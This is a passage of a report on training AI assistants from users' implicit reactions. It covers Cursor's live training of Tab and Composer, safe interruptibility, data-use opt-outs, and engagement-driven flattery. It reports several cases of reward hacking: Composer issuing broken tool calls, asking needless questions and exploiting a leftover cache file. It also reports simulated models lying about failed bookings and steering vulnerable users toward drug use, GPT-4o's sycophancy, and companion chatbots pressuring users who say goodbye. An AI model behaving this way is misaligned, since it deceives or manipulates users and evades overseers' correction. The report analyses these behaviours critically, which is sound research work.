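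### Real users, simulated users and repeated training

These studies differ in who reacted and in how the researchers measured success.

| Study | Who reacted | Main measure of success | Repeated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Paid players | Games won | Six rounds, with gains that lasted |
| *WildFeedback* | WildChat users | Benchmarks and a checklist for a language-model judge | One fixed dataset |
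| Jin and colleagues | WildChat users, and simulated users for maths | Language-model judges, ten people and maths and science tests | One fixed dataset |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | WildChat users, and simulated users for personal tastes | Benchmarks and a language-model judge | Up to 1,500 simulated replies, with gains that lasted |
| Wang and colleagues (UPSHIFT) | Simulated users | A language-model judge | None, because the model stays frozen |
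| Kongsilp | Simulated users | Tasks completed | Up to a year, with gains that faded unless the judge knew the true result |

Chen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a model can keep improving from real people's reactions, because people played a game with the retrained model and the game had a definite result. But selecting shapes is a narrow task. The WildChat studies cover a much wider range of requests, although their users never tried the retrained models.

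Kongsilp found that models that judged their own work improved for about a week, then lost most of what they had learned. A study that ended on day six would have missed the decline, so one successful round isn't enough to show that the method works. The small models and simulated users limit how far this result applies to large assistants, but none of the WildChat studies followed a model long enough to rule out a similar decline.

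### What happens to stops, retries and silent exits

None of these methods trains on the stop or retry button, and all but Kongsilp's reader get the user's reaction only from text. Most methods in this section require the user to write something, but ImplicitRM can learn from an action such as copying, and Cursor's live training of its coding assistant also uses reactions during work.

Kleine Buening and colleagues had to discard about 6,000 of the 20,000 selected conversations because they contained only one request and one answer. Such conversations are even more common in the unselected WildChat data. A model trained on users' replies therefore learns only from people who wrote again. If most people who got a short, correct answer left satisfied, the model would learn nothing from their conversations but would still learn from the complaints of the rest.

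Jin and colleagues have a second method that can use single requests. The assistant writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model uses the persona to choose the best and worst as a preference pair. The user's exit doesn't affect that choice, whether they left satisfied or not.

The closest thing to a regeneration in these conversations is a user sending essentially the same request again. Jin and colleagues found this in 4.77% of WildChat messages, almost four times as often as praise. They didn't use these messages to rewrite answers because the messages don't explain what to change. Pressing the retry button doesn't explain this either, and it provides even less text.

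A company could give the model a written description of a user's action, such as "the user stopped the answer after the second paragraph". Kleine Buening and colleagues' method could then recalculate the probability of each token as if the description were a reply. But the model would have to infer why the user stopped, and if it treated every stop as a complaint about length, it would learn to write answers that are too short.

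## Training a coding assistant continuously on its users' reactions

The methods in the previous section learn from stored conversations, in which people often reacted to an older or different model. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, also trains on reactions to the version people are using now, and replaces that version within hours. It has done this with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, and with Composer, a coding agent. Tab came first, and its simpler reward helps explain what later went wrong with Composer.

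### Learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor Tab can suggest an edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes nobody could guess the next edit from the code so far, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing.

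In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. With a reward of *a* for acceptance and a penalty of *b* for rejection, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*), so the company can set any threshold by choosing *a* and *b*. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether Tab can jump to other places in the code.

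The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% for the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The table is based on an assumed acceptance rate of 30% for the old model.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
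| Accepted | 30 | 30.3 |
| Rejected | 70 | 48.7 |
| Total reward in the simplified example | 5.0 | 10.6 |

The reward doubles even though programmers accept almost the same number of suggestions, because they have far fewer bad ones to reject. That is a benefit, but nobody can tell from the log how many useful suggestions the new model withheld. If Tab wrongly stopped making suggestions in some kind of file, it would get no acceptances there to correct the mistake. The model therefore has to keep some randomness during training, so that it occasionally makes suggestions it would usually withhold.

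An outside team rebuilt this training loop in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). Its editor plug-in records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so someone who reads a long suggestion before accepting it could be counted as rejecting it. Because the team didn't have enough real users, it had a language model score the suggestions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10. This shows that such a loop can raise a reward, but it isn't evidence about Cursor's acceptance figures.

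### Why the reactions have to be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient*, a method that makes actions more likely if they earned a positive reward and less likely if they earned a negative one. The direction in which to adjust the model is

E[ *R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) ].

In this formula, *s* is the situation (such as the code around the cursor), *a* is the model's action, *R* is the reward and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model chooses that action. ∇ is the change in the model's weights that would increase log π fastest, and E is the average over actions that the current model would choose. After an update, the company has only the previous model's actions, so an average over them no longer describes the model it is training. Data from the model being trained are called *on-policy*.

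Suppose users complain that an agent writes too many comments in its code, and one update reduces them to a sensible number. Training on the same complaints again would push the agent to cut comments that users want, and the data would contain no reactions to the new version to counter this. Frequent releases solve this by replacing the old reactions with new ones. In 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step.

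Fresh reactions are still noisy. In Composer's simulated training, the model attempts each problem several times, so Cursor can compare the attempts. RLinf points out that a live request usually gets one response and one reaction. A low reward may then reflect poor work, a hard task or the user's bad mood. Only very large batches average out such differences.

### One cycle of about five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor extended this approach to Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). RL stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor also trains Composer on simulated coding tasks, but it can imitate a computer much more accurately than the person supervising the agent. Live training uses real people instead, in a cycle of five steps:

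1. Cursor serves a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, to users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.
2. The editor records how users react, and Cursor's servers convert billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor tests the new version for serious declines in performance.
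5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one, and collection starts again.

Suppose a new checkpoint of Composer goes live at 9 a.m., and a programmer asks it to check the dates in a booking form. It edits two files. The programmer keeps one edit, undoes the other and writes, "You broke the cancellation page." The next checkpoint could be live by about 2 p.m., and the programmer's reactions would have made a tiny contribution to it, alongside many others.

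The tests in step 4 include CursorBench, a set of tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, but its description is only 390 characters long. These tests are more likely to catch a checkpoint that has become worse at programming than one that irritates people in a new way, although Cursor also tests how its models handle ambiguous requests.

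The short cycle also limits what the reward can measure. It can include users' reactions to an edit, which usually come within an hour, but not a bug that someone discovers two weeks later. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. Cursor would then have to choose between slower updates and data from older checkpoints.

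### The A/B results

Jackson and colleagues report three changes from A/B testing with Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

They don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. The latency figure must be relative because latency is a length of time, so the others probably are too. If users had sent dissatisfied follow-ups after 20% of turns, a relative drop of 3.13% would bring the share to 19.4%, while a drop of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 16.9%.

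If the relative reading is right, the changes are small but measurable for a company of Cursor's size. If the base rate were 20%, an A/B test would need about 63,000 independent turns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Cursor hasn't published the number of users, the length of the test, the base rates or the margins of error. It also doesn't say how long an edit must last to count as persisting, or how it recognises a dissatisfied message. The latter matters because the automatic classifiers described earlier often mistook ordinary requests for complaints. No independent check of the results seems to be public.

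The measures may also overlap with the reward. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so a rise in edits that persist could be a direct result of optimizing for them. Amazon's tests of Alexa had a similar problem.

### Two ways Composer gained reward without better work

To read a file or run a program, Composer writes a *tool call*, a command in a fixed format. Cursor's training system at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

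If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task, attempting it has an expected reward of −0.6 (0.2 − 0.8). A broken call removes the example from training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0. Each failed attempt makes valid calls less likely on such tasks, but nothing makes broken calls less likely, so their share grows. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, attempting the task is better whenever Composer has any chance of success.

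In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, so a good reward should favour asking when the agent is likely to get the edit wrong, and editing otherwise. Jackson and colleagues say that because of a quirk in their reward function, the incentive never switched to favour editing.

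They haven't published the function, but a reward that penalised bad edits and gave nothing for good ones would have this effect. The table compares it with a reward that also gives 1 for a good edit. Both give −1 for a bad edit.

| Chance that the edit is good | Expected reward with a bonus for good edits | Expected reward with a penalty only | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0 |
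| 60% | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |

With the bonus, editing scores higher than asking when the edit has more than a 50% chance of being good, just as showing a suggestion is worthwhile above 25% in the Tab example. Without the bonus, asking scores higher unless the edit is certain to be good. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it, but doesn't say what it changed.

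This behaviour could also make the share of persisting edits look better. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 72, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 8. Overall, 80% persist. If the agent asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the share rises to 90%, but users get eight fewer edits they would have kept. The published results don't include the editing rate or the number of questions, so a small effect of this kind remains possible.

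Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and each attempt to cheat exposes a flaw that Cursor can fix. Their argument holds only for failures that users notice and that Cursor measures. Cursor caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring the model's behaviour, and the reward alone would have encouraged more of them.

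Cheating can also show up in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file and worked out the missing function's signature from it. Monitoring tools caught that too. The announcement describes new simulated tasks in detail but doesn't mention training on users' reactions, so it is unclear how much such training contributed to Composer 2.5.

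### Why a penalty on interruptions is risky

Cursor doesn't say whether interruptions affect Composer's reward. A company could penalize them, since they are easy to record and some are complaints. An agent that does better work would then get more reward, because users would have less reason to stop it.

But the agent could also get more reward by doing less. It could complete only the safest part of a request, which gives users little reason to interrupt. It could also split the job into short turns and ask after each one whether to continue, as in the earlier example. Or its work could become harder to follow. If it combines twenty commands in one script, for example, users may notice mistakes too late.

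Suppose two agents each do 100 jobs and make a serious mistake in ten of them. The first shows each step clearly, so users notice eight of the mistakes in time and interrupt. The second gives vague descriptions, and users notice only two. A penalty on interruptions would favour the second agent, even though it leaves users with eight uncorrected mistakes instead of two. Training reinforces whatever happens to reduce interruptions, so an agent could learn to hide its mistakes without anyone designing it to.

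Training can change how an agent presents its work. During simulated training, Cursor found that Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using the terminal for everything instead of its other tools. The company added rewards to correct such habits. It doesn't link them to interruptions, but a user may find a series of terminal commands harder to check than an edit with the changes marked.

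If a company wants faster work, it can reward speed directly. Composer 2's simulated training includes a penalty based on the effort *x*, which combines measures such as the amount of text and the number of tool calls:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*)).

The settings *k* and *q* control how quickly the curve flattens. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, while three more units after the first 99 add only about 0.3. The agent therefore has a strong reason to finish an easy task quickly and can still work for a long time on a hard one. This penalty could also encourage an agent to do too little, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to make its mistakes harder to stop.

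If an agent is rewarded for edits that persist, an interruption prevents it from earning reward for edits it hasn't made yet. Even without an explicit penalty for interruptions, training could then favour actions that avoid them, including interruptions that users have good reason to make. The risk would be greatest for people who let an agent run commands without asking permission, because they rely on being able to interrupt it.

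### Agents that don't learn to avoid interruption

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how a learning agent can disregard interruptions when choosing its actions. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, leaving aside the time the robot needs to get there. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

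Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn to act as if nobody would interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions, not part of its task. Whether this works depends on how the agent learns from what happens after an interruption.

Suppose a coding agent starts a slow test program. Letting the tests finish is worth 10 and stopping them is worth 0, and the user stops them. Two standard learning methods draw different conclusions:

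- *Q-learning* values starting the tests by the best action available afterwards. It uses 10, because the agent could have let them finish.
- *Sarsa* uses the action that actually followed, so it uses 0. If users stop the tests half the time, it learns an average value of 5 and may start avoiding tests.

If *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ the next situation and γ the weight given to the future, Q-learning moves its estimate towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions *a*′. Sarsa moves towards *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action actually taken. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the calculation with one the agent might have chosen itself.

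The proof for these methods assumes that the environment has a finite number of situations, that the agent can reach each one from any other, and that it keeps trying every action indefinitely. It shows only that the bias disappears in the long run. Early in training, a stop command must sometimes fail, because an agent that people always stop at the same point would never learn what comes after it. The chance that a stop works can approach 100% only gradually, which few people would accept if the agent were deleting their files.

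Orseau and Armstrong also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments, but leave open whether it extends to methods such as the policy gradient. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) states that unmodified policy gradient methods are not safely interruptible, though a simple change can sometimes make them so. Cursor trains Tab and Composer with policy gradients, so the proof for Q-learning does not show that either is safely interruptible.

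The result also assumes that the designers have given the agent a correct reward. The warehouse robot's shutdown has nothing to do with the quality of its work, so the robot should ignore the shutdown when learning. A coding assistant has no such reward, and a stop may be the first sign that it misunderstood the request, so a company that wants to learn from interruptions can't simply have the agent ignore them.

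A compromise would be to judge the work before the stop without penalizing the agent for the stop itself. If the user explains the stop by writing "Don't install anything," the company could train the agent against the install command but not against the earlier file reads. Cursor uses a similar technique for Composer 2.5, but writes its own hints instead of using users' explanations. It inserts a hint where the model made a mistake and trains the model to behave without the hint as it would have with it.

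Leaving all interrupted turns out of the training data is also likely to introduce bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If users stop most of the bad installations, the remaining data will make installations look safer than they are. Cursor's discarded tool calls caused problems for much the same reason.

### What companies may train on, and how to refuse

Live training requires permission to use what people do in the editor. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, if a user turns Privacy Mode off, the company may store and train on code, prompts and "editor actions", which could include accepting a suggestion or undoing an edit. With Privacy Mode on, Cursor doesn't train on the user's data, though it or a model provider may still check for abuse and keep suspicious conversations for investigation.

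Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that users can turn on Privacy Mode under "General" in the editor's settings, and that administrators can require it for a whole organisation. The page is inconsistent about the default. One passage says Privacy Mode is on for all team members, and another says it is on for Enterprise teams.

Cursor also sends prompts and code to outside providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Cursor says these companies won't train on this data when Privacy Mode is on. If Privacy Mode is off and the user selects a provider's model, Cursor may share prompts and limited usage data with that provider, except for accounts created before 15 October 2025. If users connect with their own API key, the provider's privacy policy applies instead.

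SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that concern about confidential data began in the weeks before Grok Bot, a personal AI agent, launched that month. An investigation doesn't establish that any data reached SpaceX, but the editor's Privacy Mode doesn't apply to Grok Bot, which handles data separately.

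GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, also trains on individual users' data unless they opt out. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) applies this policy from 24 April 2026 to people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. The policy covers their inputs, Copilot's outputs, code snippets and "associated context". The announcement doesn't mention stops or rejected suggestions, though "associated context" could include them.

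Users can opt out under "Privacy" in GitHub's settings, and GitHub has kept the choice of anyone who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement. Opting out stops collection from then on. GitHub may share the data with affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside model providers for their own training. It doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it may use code from them that a user gives Copilot as input.

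GitHub excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise accounts from training, and Cursor's Privacy Mode excludes many professional teams. The remaining reactions therefore come disproportionately from individuals who kept the default setting or chose to share their data. If company programmers are quicker to stop an agent because its mistakes do them more harm, a model trained on other users' reactions could learn to take risks that company programmers wouldn't accept.

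## Why these signals favour longer conversations and flattery

Composer learned to ask needless questions because its reward gave it too little reason to risk an edit. Rewarding an assistant for further messages or longer sessions has a similar effect, since a question usually gets a reply. The assistant learns to keep people talking whether or not that helps them.

### How a complete answer can lose to a partial one

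Suppose a company labels an answer 1 if the user writes again and 0 if the user leaves, then trains a reward model on these labels. An answer gets a 0 whether the user left because they had what they needed or because they gave up, so the model's score only estimates the chance of another message.

Let *m* be the share of users whose need the answer meets, *a* the share of those users who write again, and *b* the share who write again among everyone else. The average reward is

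*ma* + (1 − *m*)*b* = *b* − *m*(*b* − *a*).

If *b* is larger than *a*, an answer that meets more people's needs earns less reward.

In an invented example, users ask an assistant how to renew a passport. A complete answer covers the form, the photo, the fee and the waiting time. A partial answer covers only the form and ends with "Would you like to know about the fee?" Of the users who have all they need, 10% write again, compared with 60% of those who still need something.

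| | Complete answer | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users who have what they need | 90% | 20% |
| Users who have what they need and write again | 9% | 2% |
| Users who lack something and write again | 6% | 48% |
| Average reward | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The partial answer receives more than three times as much reward as the complete one. The assistant will leave things out of some answers by chance, and training then makes such answers more common.

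Leaving out the fee is only one way to get a reply. A rude or controversial remark can draw an objection, an open question invites an answer, and praise makes people more willing to keep talking. All of these can raise *a* and *b* without meeting the user's needs.

In some products, *a* is larger than *b*. People who chat for company are likely to continue because they are enjoying themselves, so rewarding the assistant when users reply should work better there than for passport questions. But a test on a social chatbot still found problems.

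### What happened when BlenderBot sought replies

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, by Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues, used 3.1 million messages from Meta's social chatbot BlenderBot and as many from its users, all sent between August 2022 and January 2023. The researchers trained a separate classifier to predict each signal, such as whether the user replied, from the chatbot's message and the conversation so far. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate answers, and the researchers selected the one with the highest classifier score.

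Paid annotators compared the chosen answers with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen answers won minus the percentage they lost. GPT-3.5 labelled the answers by behaviour.

| How the answer was chosen | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Most probable candidate, no user signal | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
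| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Reply of at least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing answers likely to get a reply made BlenderBot more controversial, and annotators did not prefer it. Pang and colleagues suggest that these answers provoked people into responding. Choosing answers likely to get a joyful reply halved the share of controversial answers, and annotators preferred the result by 9.5 points. The content of a user's reply therefore seems to be a better guide than whether the user replies at all.

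Some of the differences are uncertain. The −1.0 lead comes from only 100 comparisons. If each behaviour percentage covers 200 answers, as the paper's appendix suggests, unfriendly answers rose from 18 to 25 when the classifier favoured answers likely to get a reply, which could easily be chance. The drop in controversial answers from 34 to 17, when it favoured answers likely to get a joyful reaction, is much less likely to be chance.

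User signals probably do not account for all the extra questions shown in the table. Information-seeking rose from 32.5% to 43.0% when the program picked the most probable candidate, without using any reactions.

Pang and colleagues also tried to predict how many more messages a user would send in the conversation, but they dropped this signal because the classifiers' accuracy stayed below 60%. Their results therefore apply to seeking the user's next reply, and rewarding total conversation length could have a different effect.

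### Learning whom to flatter

Explicit ratings have a related problem, because people may give a thumbs-up to an answer that merely pleases them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models in rounds, each time using simulated users' ratings of the current model's answers.

In one setting, a customer asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The customer couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage habits such as drug use if the user wanted approval for them.

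In a second version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In a simplified example, vulnerable users rate encouragement 1 and a warning 0, and everyone else does the opposite. The model then gets the highest average rating by encouraging only the vulnerable users.

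| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Warns everyone | 0.98 |
| Encourages the vulnerable and warns the rest | 1.00 |

Targeting vulnerable users gives the highest average, but only by two points. A company that checked average satisfaction would see a slight improvement, and a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of finding none with a vulnerable user.

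The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. When another language model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to steer customers away from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change in the trained models.

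The experiment used simulated users and models with at most 27 billion parameters, so it can't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers also wrote backgrounds that made the vulnerable users seem gullible or dependent, although they report that the result didn't depend on the exact cue. The study does show that models can learn such a strategy in training when the ratings reward it.

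### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are explicit feedback, to the training reward. The account mentions usage patterns, which are implicit feedback, only among the measures in the A/B tests that helped OpenAI decide whether to release the update. It therefore doesn't support the claim that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to maximise time spent in the app.

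OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the honest answer always gets 0.6 and the flattering one gets

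0.4(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.4 + 0.5*w*.

Raising *w* from 30% to 50% makes the flattering answer win instead of the honest one, even though neither signal has changed. Most of the assistant's other answers might look the same as before.

The A/B tests didn't catch the new model's flattery because the users in them liked the model. The tests included the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to win ratings by flattery would also do well in them. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and launched the model.

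In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. That promise is easier to check because OpenAI can act on it without first finding a good measure of satisfaction.

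*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for well-being, argues that labels rewarding affirmation teach a model to confuse emotional support with agreement. A frightened user may need comfort without being told that the fear is true, but a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish comfort from agreement.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

Most users leave without saying so, but some say goodbye, which gives an assistant a chance to try to keep them from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three collections. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

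The researchers then used GPT-4o to play users in six companion apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people judged whether the character's reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
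| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. The contrast between Flourish and the other five fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, but the audit can't show that training on engagement caused the behaviour. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though its developer has published an account of training on whether users continue. Characters in romantic fiction also beg people to stay, so a model could have learned such lines from stories.

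An experiment tested whether these replies work. After talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes, 1,161 paid participants sent a goodbye message and each received one of six replies at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
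|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm in the story | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The hint worked by making people curious, and anger led people to write more messages after all five replies. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations in which participants wrote again, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that counted every further message as a success would reward the chatbot for replies such as "You can't stop me."

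The last column matters for companies that want to measure whether people return. Grabbing the user's arm kept people longer but made them much more inclined to quit. The hint kept people the longest without significantly affecting their intention to quit. Measuring whether people return might therefore discourage crude pressure but not subtler tactics. The evidence is limited because people were reacting to one message in an app they didn't use.

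### The case for measuring engagement

People return to what helps them. Apple's users were less likely to come back within a day of an unhelpful response, and Chai brought more users back after thirty days by training against retries, even though conversations hardly got longer. Return rates over weeks should also be harder to inflate than session length, because a clever closing line can prolong a session, but a user who comes back the next week has had time to reconsider.

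A longer conversation can also be a better one. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that users tended to give richer replies, such as ones seeking explanations, after a model asked curious questions. This link was stronger in some datasets than in others, and it doesn't show that the questions helped. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) treats asking too few questions as a fault. In its audit, GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks, and exploratory comparisons suggested that it probed less with users who reported more depression, anxiety and loneliness. Training an assistant to avoid follow-up questions could make it worse for these users.

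A company therefore needs to know when more use means more benefit. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies this with a model of a person who has both impulses and considered preferences. The person decides whether to visit a platform based on their considered preferences, but once they are there, impulse can keep them from leaving. Kleinberg and his colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, though each item could also be an assistant's answer.

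The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the person still wants more.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the person still wants another.
- *p* is the probability that impulse makes the person continue anyway.

The expected number of items in a visit is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

where the first part is what the person wanted and the second is what impulse adds. The expected net benefit is

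(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If this is negative, the person doesn't visit. The table uses *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 80%, so the person wants five items on average.

| Impulse, *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 9 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0, because the person stays away | 0 |

As the platform becomes harder to leave, visits double in length and their benefit disappears, and then the person quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only *p* can change, the longest visits always leave the person with no net benefit. A company that looks only at session length would see steady improvement until the person quit.

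The model supports the idea that return is a better measure than session length, because a user's considered side decides whether to come back. Suppose the value of what else people could do with their time, *W*, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. If *p* rises from 0% to 80%, the average visit grows from five items to nine, but the share of people who visit falls from 100% to 41%, a harm that measuring only session length would miss.

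But a return shows only that a visit is worth more than nothing. The person in the table comes back whether *p* is 0% or 80%, although the benefit falls from 5 to 1. Return data would reveal this loss only if enough people were close to leaving.

These signals can fail to reveal that an assistant is spreading its help over several answers, even when the user isn't acting on impulse. Suppose one complete answer about passports has a value of 6 and takes one unit of time, for a net benefit of 5. If the assistant spreads the same help over five answers, each worth 1.2 and taking just as long, the net benefit is 1. The user loses time but still has a reason to return. This is the second way engagement can mislead in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, where sessions last longer because each item is worth less.

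The model also assumes that people correctly judge how much a visit benefits them, and flattery can distort that judgement. In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, participants who recognised blatant flattery still felt drawn to it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots in hundreds of conversations over several months. A company that judged satisfaction only by how often users return would count these people among its most satisfied.

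In those logs, messages expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, and messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience predicted that it would be more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and someone already attached to a chatbot may both talk about love and keep writing. But whatever the cause, a reward model that predicts conversation length could give such messages high scores, because long conversations often follow them.

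An assistant can also learn to try directly to bring users back. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a language-model judge a checklist of unwanted engagement tactics, including making users feel guilty for being away and leaving topics open for next time. A company could run such a checklist before a release, as OpenAI should have done for flattery. But the checklist also includes phrases such as "I'm always here for you," which may be ordinary kindness or a way to keep the user coming back, depending on the conversation.

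### Comparing the remedies

Asking people later is the most direct way to find out whether a conversation helped them. A survey sent a week afterwards could reach someone who thanked the assistant for a train ticket and has since found out it was the wrong one. The survey should go to a random sample that includes people who have stopped using the product.

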